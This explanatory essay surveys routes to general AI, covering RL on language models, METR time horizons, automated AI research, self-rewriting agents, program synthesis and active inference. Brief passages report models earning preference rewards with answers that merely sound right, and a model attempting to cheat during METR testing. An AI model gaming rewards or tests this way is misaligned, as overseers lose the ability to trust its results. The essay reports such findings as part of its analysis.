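OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their systems in the order LeCun recommends, with prediction first and trial and error second, but their systems mostly learn to predict human writing. The main argument for this is efficiency, since people have already done the experiments, made the mistakes and written up the results. A network that learns to predict this writing gains broad but uneven knowledge of almost everything people write about, and trial and error can start from there. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) says that pretraining "establishes the foundations" of a model and reinforcement learning "unlocks" many of its most important abilities.

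A learner that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and pretraining on text also helps avoid this problem. Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the system has 100,000 tokens to choose from. If it chooses at random, it has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of getting the answer. A pretrained model might get it right twice in eight tries, which is plenty for RL to work with. Self-play solved this problem in Go because one of two random players always wins, but two systems choosing tokens at random would almost never produce a working program.

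### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. Better prediction requires more knowledge. For example, a network that has in some form learned about oxygen can more easily complete a sentence about a gas that relit a glowing splint.

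Pretraining produces a model that continues documents, which isn't the same as answering people. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, as in an exam paper. Engineers therefore fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and engineers use reinforcement learning to train the model to write answers that this network scores highly. The reward at this stage is a prediction of what people will prefer, so a model can earn it with an answer that merely sounds right.

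RL with verifiable rewards replaces the opinion with an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the known solution, a program passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts a proof. These checks cost very little, so a company can run them millions of times. A model can't earn reward from them through flattery, but it can still cheat. When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested an OpenAI model in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers counted the model's attempts to cheat.

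During this stage, models also learn to reason at length before they answer. The reward doesn't specify how long to reason, but attempts in which the model tries several approaches and checks the result tend to succeed more often, so training makes them more common. Khatri and colleagues allowed about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per problem in most of their experiments, and ended the reasoning with a fixed phrase when it exceeded that limit.

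Tools turn the model into an agent. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output comes back as the next observation. A programming task might take hundreds of such steps, with a reward only at the end if the tests pass. This is the loop of observation, action and reward described at the start of the Alberta Plan, with a language model as the policy. Unlike the agent in the Alberta Plan, the model works on tasks that end, and its training also ends.

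### Eight attempts at one problem

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known openly described example of RL with verifiable rewards. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their own methods.) For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. The update, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

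advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six are wrong and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A cap limits how far one batch of attempts can change any token's probability. With a cap of 20%, a token in a right attempt that had a probability of 0.30 gets no further push once it reaches 0.36.

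The formula also determines which problems the model learns from. If only one attempt in eight is right, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, but if seven are right, each of them gets only 0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Engineers therefore have to keep finding problems that the model solves some of the time. In Go, they don't have to do this because the improving opponent keeps the games at a suitable difficulty.

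GRPO is crude compared with temporal-difference learning. It uses the group average in place of a value function, so it can't identify which part of an attempt was good. If a correct solution includes a thousand tokens spent on an approach that failed, those tokens get +1.73 too. Such errors average out over many attempts, but this takes a lot of computation. LeCun's complaint that a reward carries little information applies strongly here, because the model may write 10,000 tokens and get back a single bit.

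It works all the same. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without any example answers, and the success rate of this version, R1-Zero, on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. By Khatri and colleagues' account, this took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining. This is the companies' argument in miniature, since the expensive knowledge was already there and a small amount of practice made it usable. (Whether such practice adds new abilities or brings out existing ones is disputed.)

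RL also seems to do less damage than imitation to a model's abilities outside the subject it is trained on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training two mid-sized models on mathematics, RL on 48,000 problems and imitation of 40,000 worked solutions. Imitation made one model, Gemma, worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. RL always improved mathematics scores, but scores in other subjects rose or fell depending on the model and the subject. They explain this by saying that imitation reinforces only the method in the demonstration, whereas RL reinforces every method that reaches the right answer, roughly in the proportions the model already used.

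That is a point in favour of RL, but the mixed results in other subjects count against the companies' hope that practice on checkable tasks will make a model better in general. In these experiments, success at mathematics was a poor predictor of results in other subjects.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how results grow with the computing spent on RL. They found that for a given model and set of training problems, the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

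R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing used so far, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the highest success rate the curve approaches, C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, a model starts at 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 0.40 after 2,000 hours, 0.52 after 8,000 and about 0.58 after 32,000. Quadrupling the computing to 128,000 hours adds less than two percentage points.

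In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. A laboratory can use such curves to compare methods early and drop those whose performance would level off at a low ceiling, even if they start well. Even a small technical choice can change the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while several popular refinements mostly changed how fast the model reached it. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, so when a curve flattens, the approach may still produce gains with a larger pretrained model.

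The curves describe performance only on problems of the same kind as those in training, mostly in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for curves of this shape, but in their smaller experiments, how well the curves predicted later results depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested. Researchers can't infer from a good fit on competition problems how much RL it would take to produce a good research scientist.

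Companies have increased RL training very quickly. Khatri and colleagues estimate that it grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, the company's first two generations of reasoning models. RL's current share of training costs doesn't appear to be public, but it affects how long such growth can continue. If RL costs 4% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about a third to the total bill. A second tenfold increase makes RL cost four times as much as pretraining, and from then on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, used this argument to predict that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL would take up a sizable fraction of spending. At the time, the length of task that models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was still doubling at that rate in November 2026,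 according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

### What the agents can do

The figures on task length come from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the "50% time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to the agent several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter than the person's.

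GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year, and Opus 4.6 later reached about twelve. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. For their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

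The trend in METR's time horizons seems solid, though the individual horizons are less so. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the way METR handles human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Plausible errors in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The same proportional increase in task length can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

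More importantly, METR's tasks are less messy than real work. Most are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares the agent with someone new to the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured agents on the company's own research, and Udinmwen (2026) reports the main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without help, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models. So agents that can do about half of METR's week-long tasks may be able to do only half of the tasks that take a researcher an afternoon. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects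 of an employee.

Judgement is these models' weakest point. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff did not consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this from the training, because RL with verifiable rewards improves skills that a program can check, and nobody has a program that checks whether a research direction is worth two years of work. Models have gained many checkable skills in the past year or two, which the companies could cite as a reason to expect better judgement, but those skills came from a training method that needs such a check.

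### Using AI to find the missing methods

The companies want their systems to take over AI research, including the search for better methods, and don't claim that their present method is the last one needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision. It cites safety as one reason, since such research "could help us solve alignment", the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions. For now, OpenAI says, "people still set our research priorities" and judge which results to pursue.

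Progress in this area is harder to measure than activity. OpenAI's research staff run 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. The most direct evidence on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations,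 so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing. If each had contributed half of past progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, progress in algorithms must triple for the total to double. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at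 about 12 times.

If better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this loop into three links. Better AI has clearly added a lot of research labour. More labour has so far led to more total research, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow research later, and some algorithms may prove useful only at a very large scale. The last link, from more research to better AI, is only a little stronger than he had thought. Davidson also attributes some of the recent speed-up to RL having made progress easier, a gain that may fade once RL takes up a large part of the budget. He concludes that continued acceleration "still could go either way", which seems about right when so much of the evidence is secret.

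### If the rival method comes from the system it was meant to replace

Automated research complicates any comparison between the programmes. If Sutton, Silver or LeCun is right about what current systems lack, a sufficiently good automated researcher might supply it. It could write code for the first steps of the Alberta Plan and test thousands of variants, whereas Oak Lab plans to have at most fifteen people. If that work succeeded, Sutton would have been right about what general intelligence requires, but OpenAI's approach would have been the quickest way to build it. An automated search, though not one run by a language model, has already produced Disco57, the learning rule that beat all earlier ones on Atari.

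When a language model does well at research, this supports the companies' route, but it isn't evidence that general intelligence can do without continual learning or a world model. To refute the companies, Sutton would have to show both that language models lack something important and that they can't help to find it.

There are good reasons to doubt that they will. The main gap in Oak is in generating features, and researchers have no automatic score for deciding which method deserves years of effort. METR found models weakest at this kind of judgement. Javed also expects results from Oak Lab's approach to get worse before they get better, so an automated researcher that kept only what improved a benchmark this week would discard it. An automated researcher would probably do better at a problem like Step 1, where a learner has to set its own step sizes and an experiment gives a clear answer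 within minutes.

The companies also have to want the answer. People still choose what their research agents work on, and a firm with a successful product has a strong reason to use those agents to improve it. The argument is also hard to refute, because researchers in every camp now have access to language models. If Oak Lab succeeds with code that a language model wrote, both sides will claim credit.

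Full automation would bring a danger that the other programmes have hardly faced yet. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build ever better successors. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Hassabis between the camps

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led Google DeepMind until August 2026, has worked on both reinforcement learning (RL) and language models. 虎嗅's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's history, describes how he favored RL and underestimated language models. Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI focused on text instead, because he believed that compressing data well amounts to intelligence. To catch up after ChatGPT's success, Google merged its two AI laboratories under Hassabis, who then oversaw its Gemini language models.

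Even so, in June 2026 he doubted that models could reach AGI by improving themselves through text and code alone, according to AI科技大本营's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”* (2026). He said that intelligence has to understand the physical world, and that this is one reason DeepMind works on video models such as Veo. He compared human imagination to a physics simulator, drawing on his own research on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The same month, in 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he said that giving a model more text to look back on doesn't solve long-term memory, and that the next step for AI is to start asking questions.

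Hassabis has also long wanted to add the kind of search that AlphaGo used. The language model would propose, the world model would predict, and search would work through the possibilities. This combination draws on every camp's ideas but doesn't fully satisfy any of them. Silver would object to building it on human text. LeCun also wants a world model, but he considers generating video a waste of effort. Sutton would ask when the system learns anything after its release, and more memory alone is unlikely to satisfy him.

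*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test that Hassabis has proposed for general intelligence. An AI would be trained only on what people knew before 1901, to see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Hassabis considers high scores on fixed benchmarks a much weaker sign, showing at most that a system has been optimised for narrow tasks. A pass would be very strong evidence that a system trained on human text can go well beyond it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because there is far less writing from before 1901 than current models train on, and the system might have had too little to learn from.

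## Evolutionary search, program synthesis and brain-based designs

Smaller groups of researchers think the larger research programmes all leave something out. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks people design too much by hand and wants an automatic process to invent the learning algorithm itself. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks neural networks need far too many examples and that machines should search for short programs instead. Others base their designs on the brain. Some replace reward with the avoidance of surprise, and some copy the repeating structure of the cortex.

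| Route | Who designs the learning algorithm | What the system searches | What guides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | An automatic process, as far as possible | Designs for agents, and tasks to train them on | Test scores, often with a preference for novelty |
| Program synthesis | People | Short programs | Brevity and fit to the examples |
| Active inference | People, following a theory of the brain | Courses of action | Preferred observations and information gained |
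| Thousand Brains | People, copying the cortex | Possible objects and their positions | Agreement between sensations and stored models |

### Letting an algorithm design the agent

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) describes most AI research as a "manual" path, in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence and someone then has to combine them. He lists nearly sixty candidate blocks, including Dyna, options, value functions, world models and planning algorithms. Sixty blocks form 1,770 pairs, and the blocks in any pair might interfere with each other. The most ambitious combinations he knew of joined about six to thirteen blocks. By this standard the Alberta Plan is manual too, since Sutton and colleagues chose the parts of Oak themselves.

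Clune's alternative is an "AI-generating algorithm", which would produce general AI from a simple start. It would have to generate network architectures, learning rules and training environments. Disco57, the machine-discovered learning rule from Silver's colleagues, is an example of generating learning rules. Clune considers environments the hardest of the three and, at the time he wrote, the least studied and understood.

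In POET, a 2019 system that Clune helped build, the tasks became harder as the learners improved. It generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. Some walkers eventually crossed courses that walkers trained only on those courses, with the same method, could not. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and learnable, as biological evolution and science seem to do.

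Clune argues, citing Sutton, that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. His other main argument is that evolution, a very unintelligent algorithm, has already produced the human mind, so evolution is the only path that we know can work. But he concedes that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". Its success therefore doesn't show whether anyone could run enough computation to repeat it, and nobody knows which features of the Earth a version using less computation could leave out.

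### An agent that rewrites its own code

Language models have made this kind of search much more efficient, because they can propose sensible changes instead of random mutations. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune co-wrote, replaced the proof with a test.

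Their system starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model, two simple tools and the code that connects them. At each iteration it does the following:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a small set of programming tasks, and a larger set if it does well.
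4. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

When choosing a parent, the system favours agents with high scores and few children. In a simplified version, it could weight each agent by dividing its score by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has three children then gets a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 30% and has none gets 0.3. The weaker agent is three times as likely to be chosen because the system has not yet tested any of its descendants.

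After 80 iterations, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The changes were mostly practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and picking the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents, so a method that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Progress was weaker when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive or held fixed the agent that makes the changes.

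The new code also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. This is good evidence that the search found better ways of working that don't depend on one model's quirks. But the search never changed the language model's weights, so nearly all of the agent's knowledge came from human text. The system also could not edit the rule for choosing parents, which Zhang and colleagues wrote. One run took about two weeks.

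Later systems loosen some of these limits. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes in one program, so the method of making changes can also improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys, scores an agent by how productive its descendants are as a group. These systems are close to the automated research that OpenAI and Anthropic pursue, but they deliberately keep many unpromising lines going.

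Evolutionary search is a form of learning by trial and error in which each trial is a whole agent and the reward is its test score. The search itself does no planning, but if planning is useful, the agents it evolves should end up able to plan. This is why Clune can list Dyna among the things to discover. Clune and Sutton could arrive at the same agent by different routes, and would then disagree only about whether evolutionary search or human researchers should have designed it.

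In June 2026, UKRI, the British government's research funder, announced the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) and a second lab, led by University College London. The two labs share up to £60 million. Each receives about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment planned for autumn 2026. Jakob Foerster of Oxford leads BOLD, which brings together five research groups from three universities to look for breakthroughs outside the current approach to language models, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*.

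The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* lists three aims for BOLD. The first is to train networks without backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change. The second is to develop AI that works alongside people, for example as a "co-scientist", and the third is to develop robots that learn from limited data using onboard computing power. Only the first is close to Clune's programme, and none is specifically about generating environments.

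### Programs from three examples

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If one system learns a game from ten rounds and another reaches the same level after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided its designers didn't build in the answer. Fast learners also score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, but built-in knowledge doesn't lower the score. A program with a built-in perfect chess strategy would get the maximum score for chess under their formula but a score near zero under Chollet's definition.

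His ARC-AGI puzzles try to measure this efficiency. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to apply the same rule to a new grid. Here is a much simpler puzzle of the same kind, in which each group of three digits is a row, 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours:

| Example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 000 / 000 | 101 / 000 / 000 |
| 2 | 000 / 000 / 200 | 000 / 000 / 202 |
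| 3 | 000 / 003 / 000 | 000 / 303 / 000 |

Suppose the solver has four operations: mirror a grid left to right, turn it clockwise, copy its left column onto its right column, and lay one grid over another. It tries the shortest programs first. Mirroring alone fails on the first example because it moves the 1 instead of adding a second 1. Copying the left column works for the first two examples, but in the third the left column is empty, so the program erases the 3.

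The solver then tries programs with two operations. Rotating the grid and laying the result over the original fits the first example but not the second. Mirroring the grid instead of rotating it fits all three. Given the new input 450 / 000 / 006, this program produces 454 / 000 / 606.

The preference for short programs comes from the minimum description length principle. The solver minimises the combined length of the program and the corrections needed to reproduce the examples exactly. The column-copying program is shorter but needs a correction for the third example, which would normally add more length than one extra operation. AIXI favours short programs in nearly the same way.

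Finding the program is the hard part. With 50 operations to choose from, there are 2,500 sequences of two operations and over 300 million of five. If a neural network could reliably narrow each choice to five likely operations based on the puzzle, only 3,125 sequences of five would remain. AlphaGo's network made its search manageable in the same way.

### Ndea and the puzzles that language models solved

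Ndea, the company Chollet started with Mike Knoop, wants to build a general learner on this basis. The Decoder describes a design in which deep learning extracts reusable pieces of program from large datasets and predicts which ones suit a new problem. A symbolic search then combines these into a program, and useful new pieces go into a library. Oak similarly turns features that prove useful into options that later plans can build on.

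In a 2026 interview, Chollet said Ndea is developing a method called "symbolic descent" to replace the usual gradient-based training of neural networks. He puts the chance of success at around 10–15% and thinks the core of a general intelligence might take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, according to Summify's summary of the interview, *François Chollet*. Y Combinator, a startup investor that backs Ndea, lists a team of 15 in its company profile, *Ndea*.

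Program search can solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used evolutionary search to find the programs that best compress each puzzle's examples. Their system solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on a hidden set at $0.20 per puzzle. A combination of the two systems reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests that program search solved some puzzles the winner's neural network could not.

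But systems built on language models have since gone far beyond this. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In it, several copies of an open-source language model independently write and test programs that turn inputs into outputs, and another agent inspects and revises the results.

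Frieder's entry supports Chollet's claim that writing a program and checking it against the examples is a very good way to solve such puzzles. But the system used an ordinary language model, which weakens the argument that machine learning needs a new foundation. Chollet replies that models beat ARC-AGI-2 through training on rewards that a program can check, and did not necessarily become better at handling novelty. His definition gives him some support, since a language model starts with vastly more knowledge than a person brings to a grid puzzle. But Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so efficient learners may not have to be symbolic.

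A short program could also serve as an agent's world model. It would have an advantage over a network, because a program that captures a rule exactly stays accurate however far ahead the agent looks. The grid puzzles don't test this, since the solver never acts and can't choose which examples it sees. (ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small games that the solver has to explore.)

### Acting to avoid surprise

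Active inference is a theory of the brain by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. Animals survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so a healthy fish should very rarely find itself out of water. Friston proposes that animals act to avoid observations that are surprising for their kind of creature. The surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to it. A probability of 0.9 gives a surprise of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

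To choose what to do, the agent compares courses of action by their expected free energy, and picks the one with the lowest:

G(π) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[D_KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))]

Here π is a course of action, o stands for the observations it may lead to, and s is the hidden state of the world. C expresses the agent's preferences as probabilities of what it "expects" to observe. The first term is the average surprise of the coming observations under these preferences. The second is the information gain, the average distance between the agent's beliefs about the world before the observations, q(s | π), and after them, q(s | o, π). This term has a minus sign because information makes a course of action more attractive.

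Suppose a robot with a low battery considers its dock equally likely to be in the left room or the right one. Its preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being on charge and 0.1 to not being on charge. If it waits, it stays uncharged and learns nothing, so G is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If it reads a floor plan on the wall, it also stays uncharged but learns which room the dock is in. That information lowers G by ln 2, or 0.69, to 1.61, so the robot reads the plan. Reading it again would add no information, so docking, with a G of about 0.11, is then the best choice.

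The robot explored without the separate bonus that a Dyna agent needs to find the shortcut in the maze. However, the formula still includes reward, in the form of preferences. A familiar objection is that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark room, where nothing happens. The usual answer is that an animal's preferences make hunger in a dark room very surprising, but then the preferences act as the reward. If a designer sets ln p(o | C) equal to the reward plus a constant, the first term becomes negative expected reward, and active inference becomes RL with a particular curiosity bonus. The designer must still choose how strong the preferences are, which determines how much reward the agent will give up for information.

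*AXIOM* (2025) tested an agent built on these ideas against DreamerV3 and BBF, two strong RL agents that learn from relatively little experience. The agent treats the screen as a set of objects with readable properties such as position, colour and shape. It learns how each type of object moves and what happens when objects meet, and adds to its model when it needs to. After 10,000 steps in each of the small arcade-style games tested, its average total reward equalled or exceeded that of the other two agents.

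By comparison, Wayfarer trained on 200 million frames per Atari game, although those games are much harder. AXIOM's speed owes a lot to its built-in assumptions. As *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) explains, it assumes a world of separate objects that rarely interact and whose motion breaks down into straight-line pieces. These assumptions fit arcade games well, but a kitchen with running water and crumpled towels would be a worse fit. The result is therefore better evidence for object-based world models than for replacing reward, especially since AXIOM receives the games' rewards as part of its input. AXIOM learns a model of its world and uses that model to choose actions, much as Sutton and LeCun recommend.

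Active inference and the larger programmes have since moved a little closer together. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) connects the mathematics Friston uses to the term that keeps LeCun's newer models from collapsing.

### Many small models that vote

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, bases his approach on the cortex, which consists of many thousands of columns with a similar structure. In his Thousand Brains theory, every column learns its own models of whole objects by tracking what it senses at each location as the body moves. The columns then vote on which object is present.

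*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first system made of software "learning modules" modelled on the column. For example, three modules might each receive input from a fingertip touching an unseen object. One detects a curved rim, which fits a mug, a glass or a bowl. Another detects a handle, which fits a mug or a jug. The third detects a flat base, which fits all four. Each module stores features at locations in an object's own frame of reference, so the modules can also check whether the distance between the rim and the handle fits the object. Only the mug fits all the evidence, so the system can recognise it with very little movement.

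In experiments with Monty, *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) found that voting and well-chosen movements made recognition faster. Monty also learned new objects continually and with little computation, because it directly stores what it senses at each location instead of retraining a whole network. Continual learning is one of the abilities Sutton finds most lacking in current systems. The modules also plan, in a limited sense, when they choose the movement that will best distinguish the remaining possibilities.

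Monty is a first-generation system, and being able to recognise a mug doesn't mean it can decide what to do with one. The theory explains much more about how an agent might build its world model than about where its goals would come from. If the theory works, its most natural use might be in an agent like Sutton's, as the perception component, which he and his colleagues consider the least understood part of their design.

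## Does starting from human data limit what an AI can learn?

Nearly all of today's strongest AI systems began by imitating people. Silver and Sutton argue that imitation can make a system competent at what people already do but can't take it further. The companies that build language models mostly agree that imitation alone has this limit. They treat human text as a starting point and expect reinforcement learning to take their models further.

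The disagreement is about how training first on human text affects a system that later learns by trial and error. This training may limit the system permanently, if the system keeps trying only what a person would try. It may just save time, so that a system without it would reach the same abilities later. Or it may be indispensable, because an agent that starts from nothing in a complicated world never succeeds often enough to learn. Silver's company is betting that human data limits the system, though he and Sutton are more cautious in their paper.

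### Sutton's case against imitation

In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a good "prior", a set of reasonable first guesses, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton rejected the word "prior" because, he argued, a prior is an initial belief about what is true, so it makes sense only if something can later show whether it was true. Learning to predict text shows a model only whether a person wrote a sentence, not whether it was the right thing to say. In RL the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test whatever people have told it.

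That is a good objection to a model fresh from pretraining, but a much weaker one to current models, which then train on verifiable rewards. When Patel brought up language models' gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a system can have a goal in mathematics but considered mathematics a special case.

Sutton's historical argument is harder to answer. He said that starting with human knowledge and adding scalable methods later isn't bad in principle, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge, and then lose to those who never relied on it. This argument is about how researchers behave, so it gives a laboratory a reason to worry about its habits, but it doesn't show that a network trained on text can't learn something that no text contains.

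Patel and Sutton also disagreed about whether children begin by imitating, as Patel thought. Sutton replied that infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone giving them examples of the right movements. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who points out that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this copying a small addition to trial and error, and thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding people. That addition may matter a great deal if the aim is a machine that does science, which is beyond a squirrel's abilities.

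### Patel and Karpathy reply

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argued that imitation and RL are not opposites. He suggested that pretraining is RL with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses the next token and earns more reward the better it predicted the real one. The comparison omits a point Sutton had already raised in the interview, that a prediction doesn't affect what comes next. The text is the same whatever the model guesses, so the model never learns what its own actions lead to.

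Patel's better argument compares human data to fossil fuels, an analogy he takes from Ilya Sutskever. Coal will run out, but burning it wasn't a mistake, because nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. Similarly, AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman. Patel expects that a method with no human knowledge will eventually beat everything else, but he doubts that it will come first. If language models reach general intelligence before such a method does, he thinks the successors they build will probably follow Sutton's vision.

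In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), who worked at OpenAI in its early years, disputes the two examples that people usually give to show that learning from scratch is possible. He considers Go too simple and closed a world to tell us much about a messy one, and he denies that animals start from scratch. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it could never do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution gave it a brain that was nearly ready. AI companies can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on the internet instead, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

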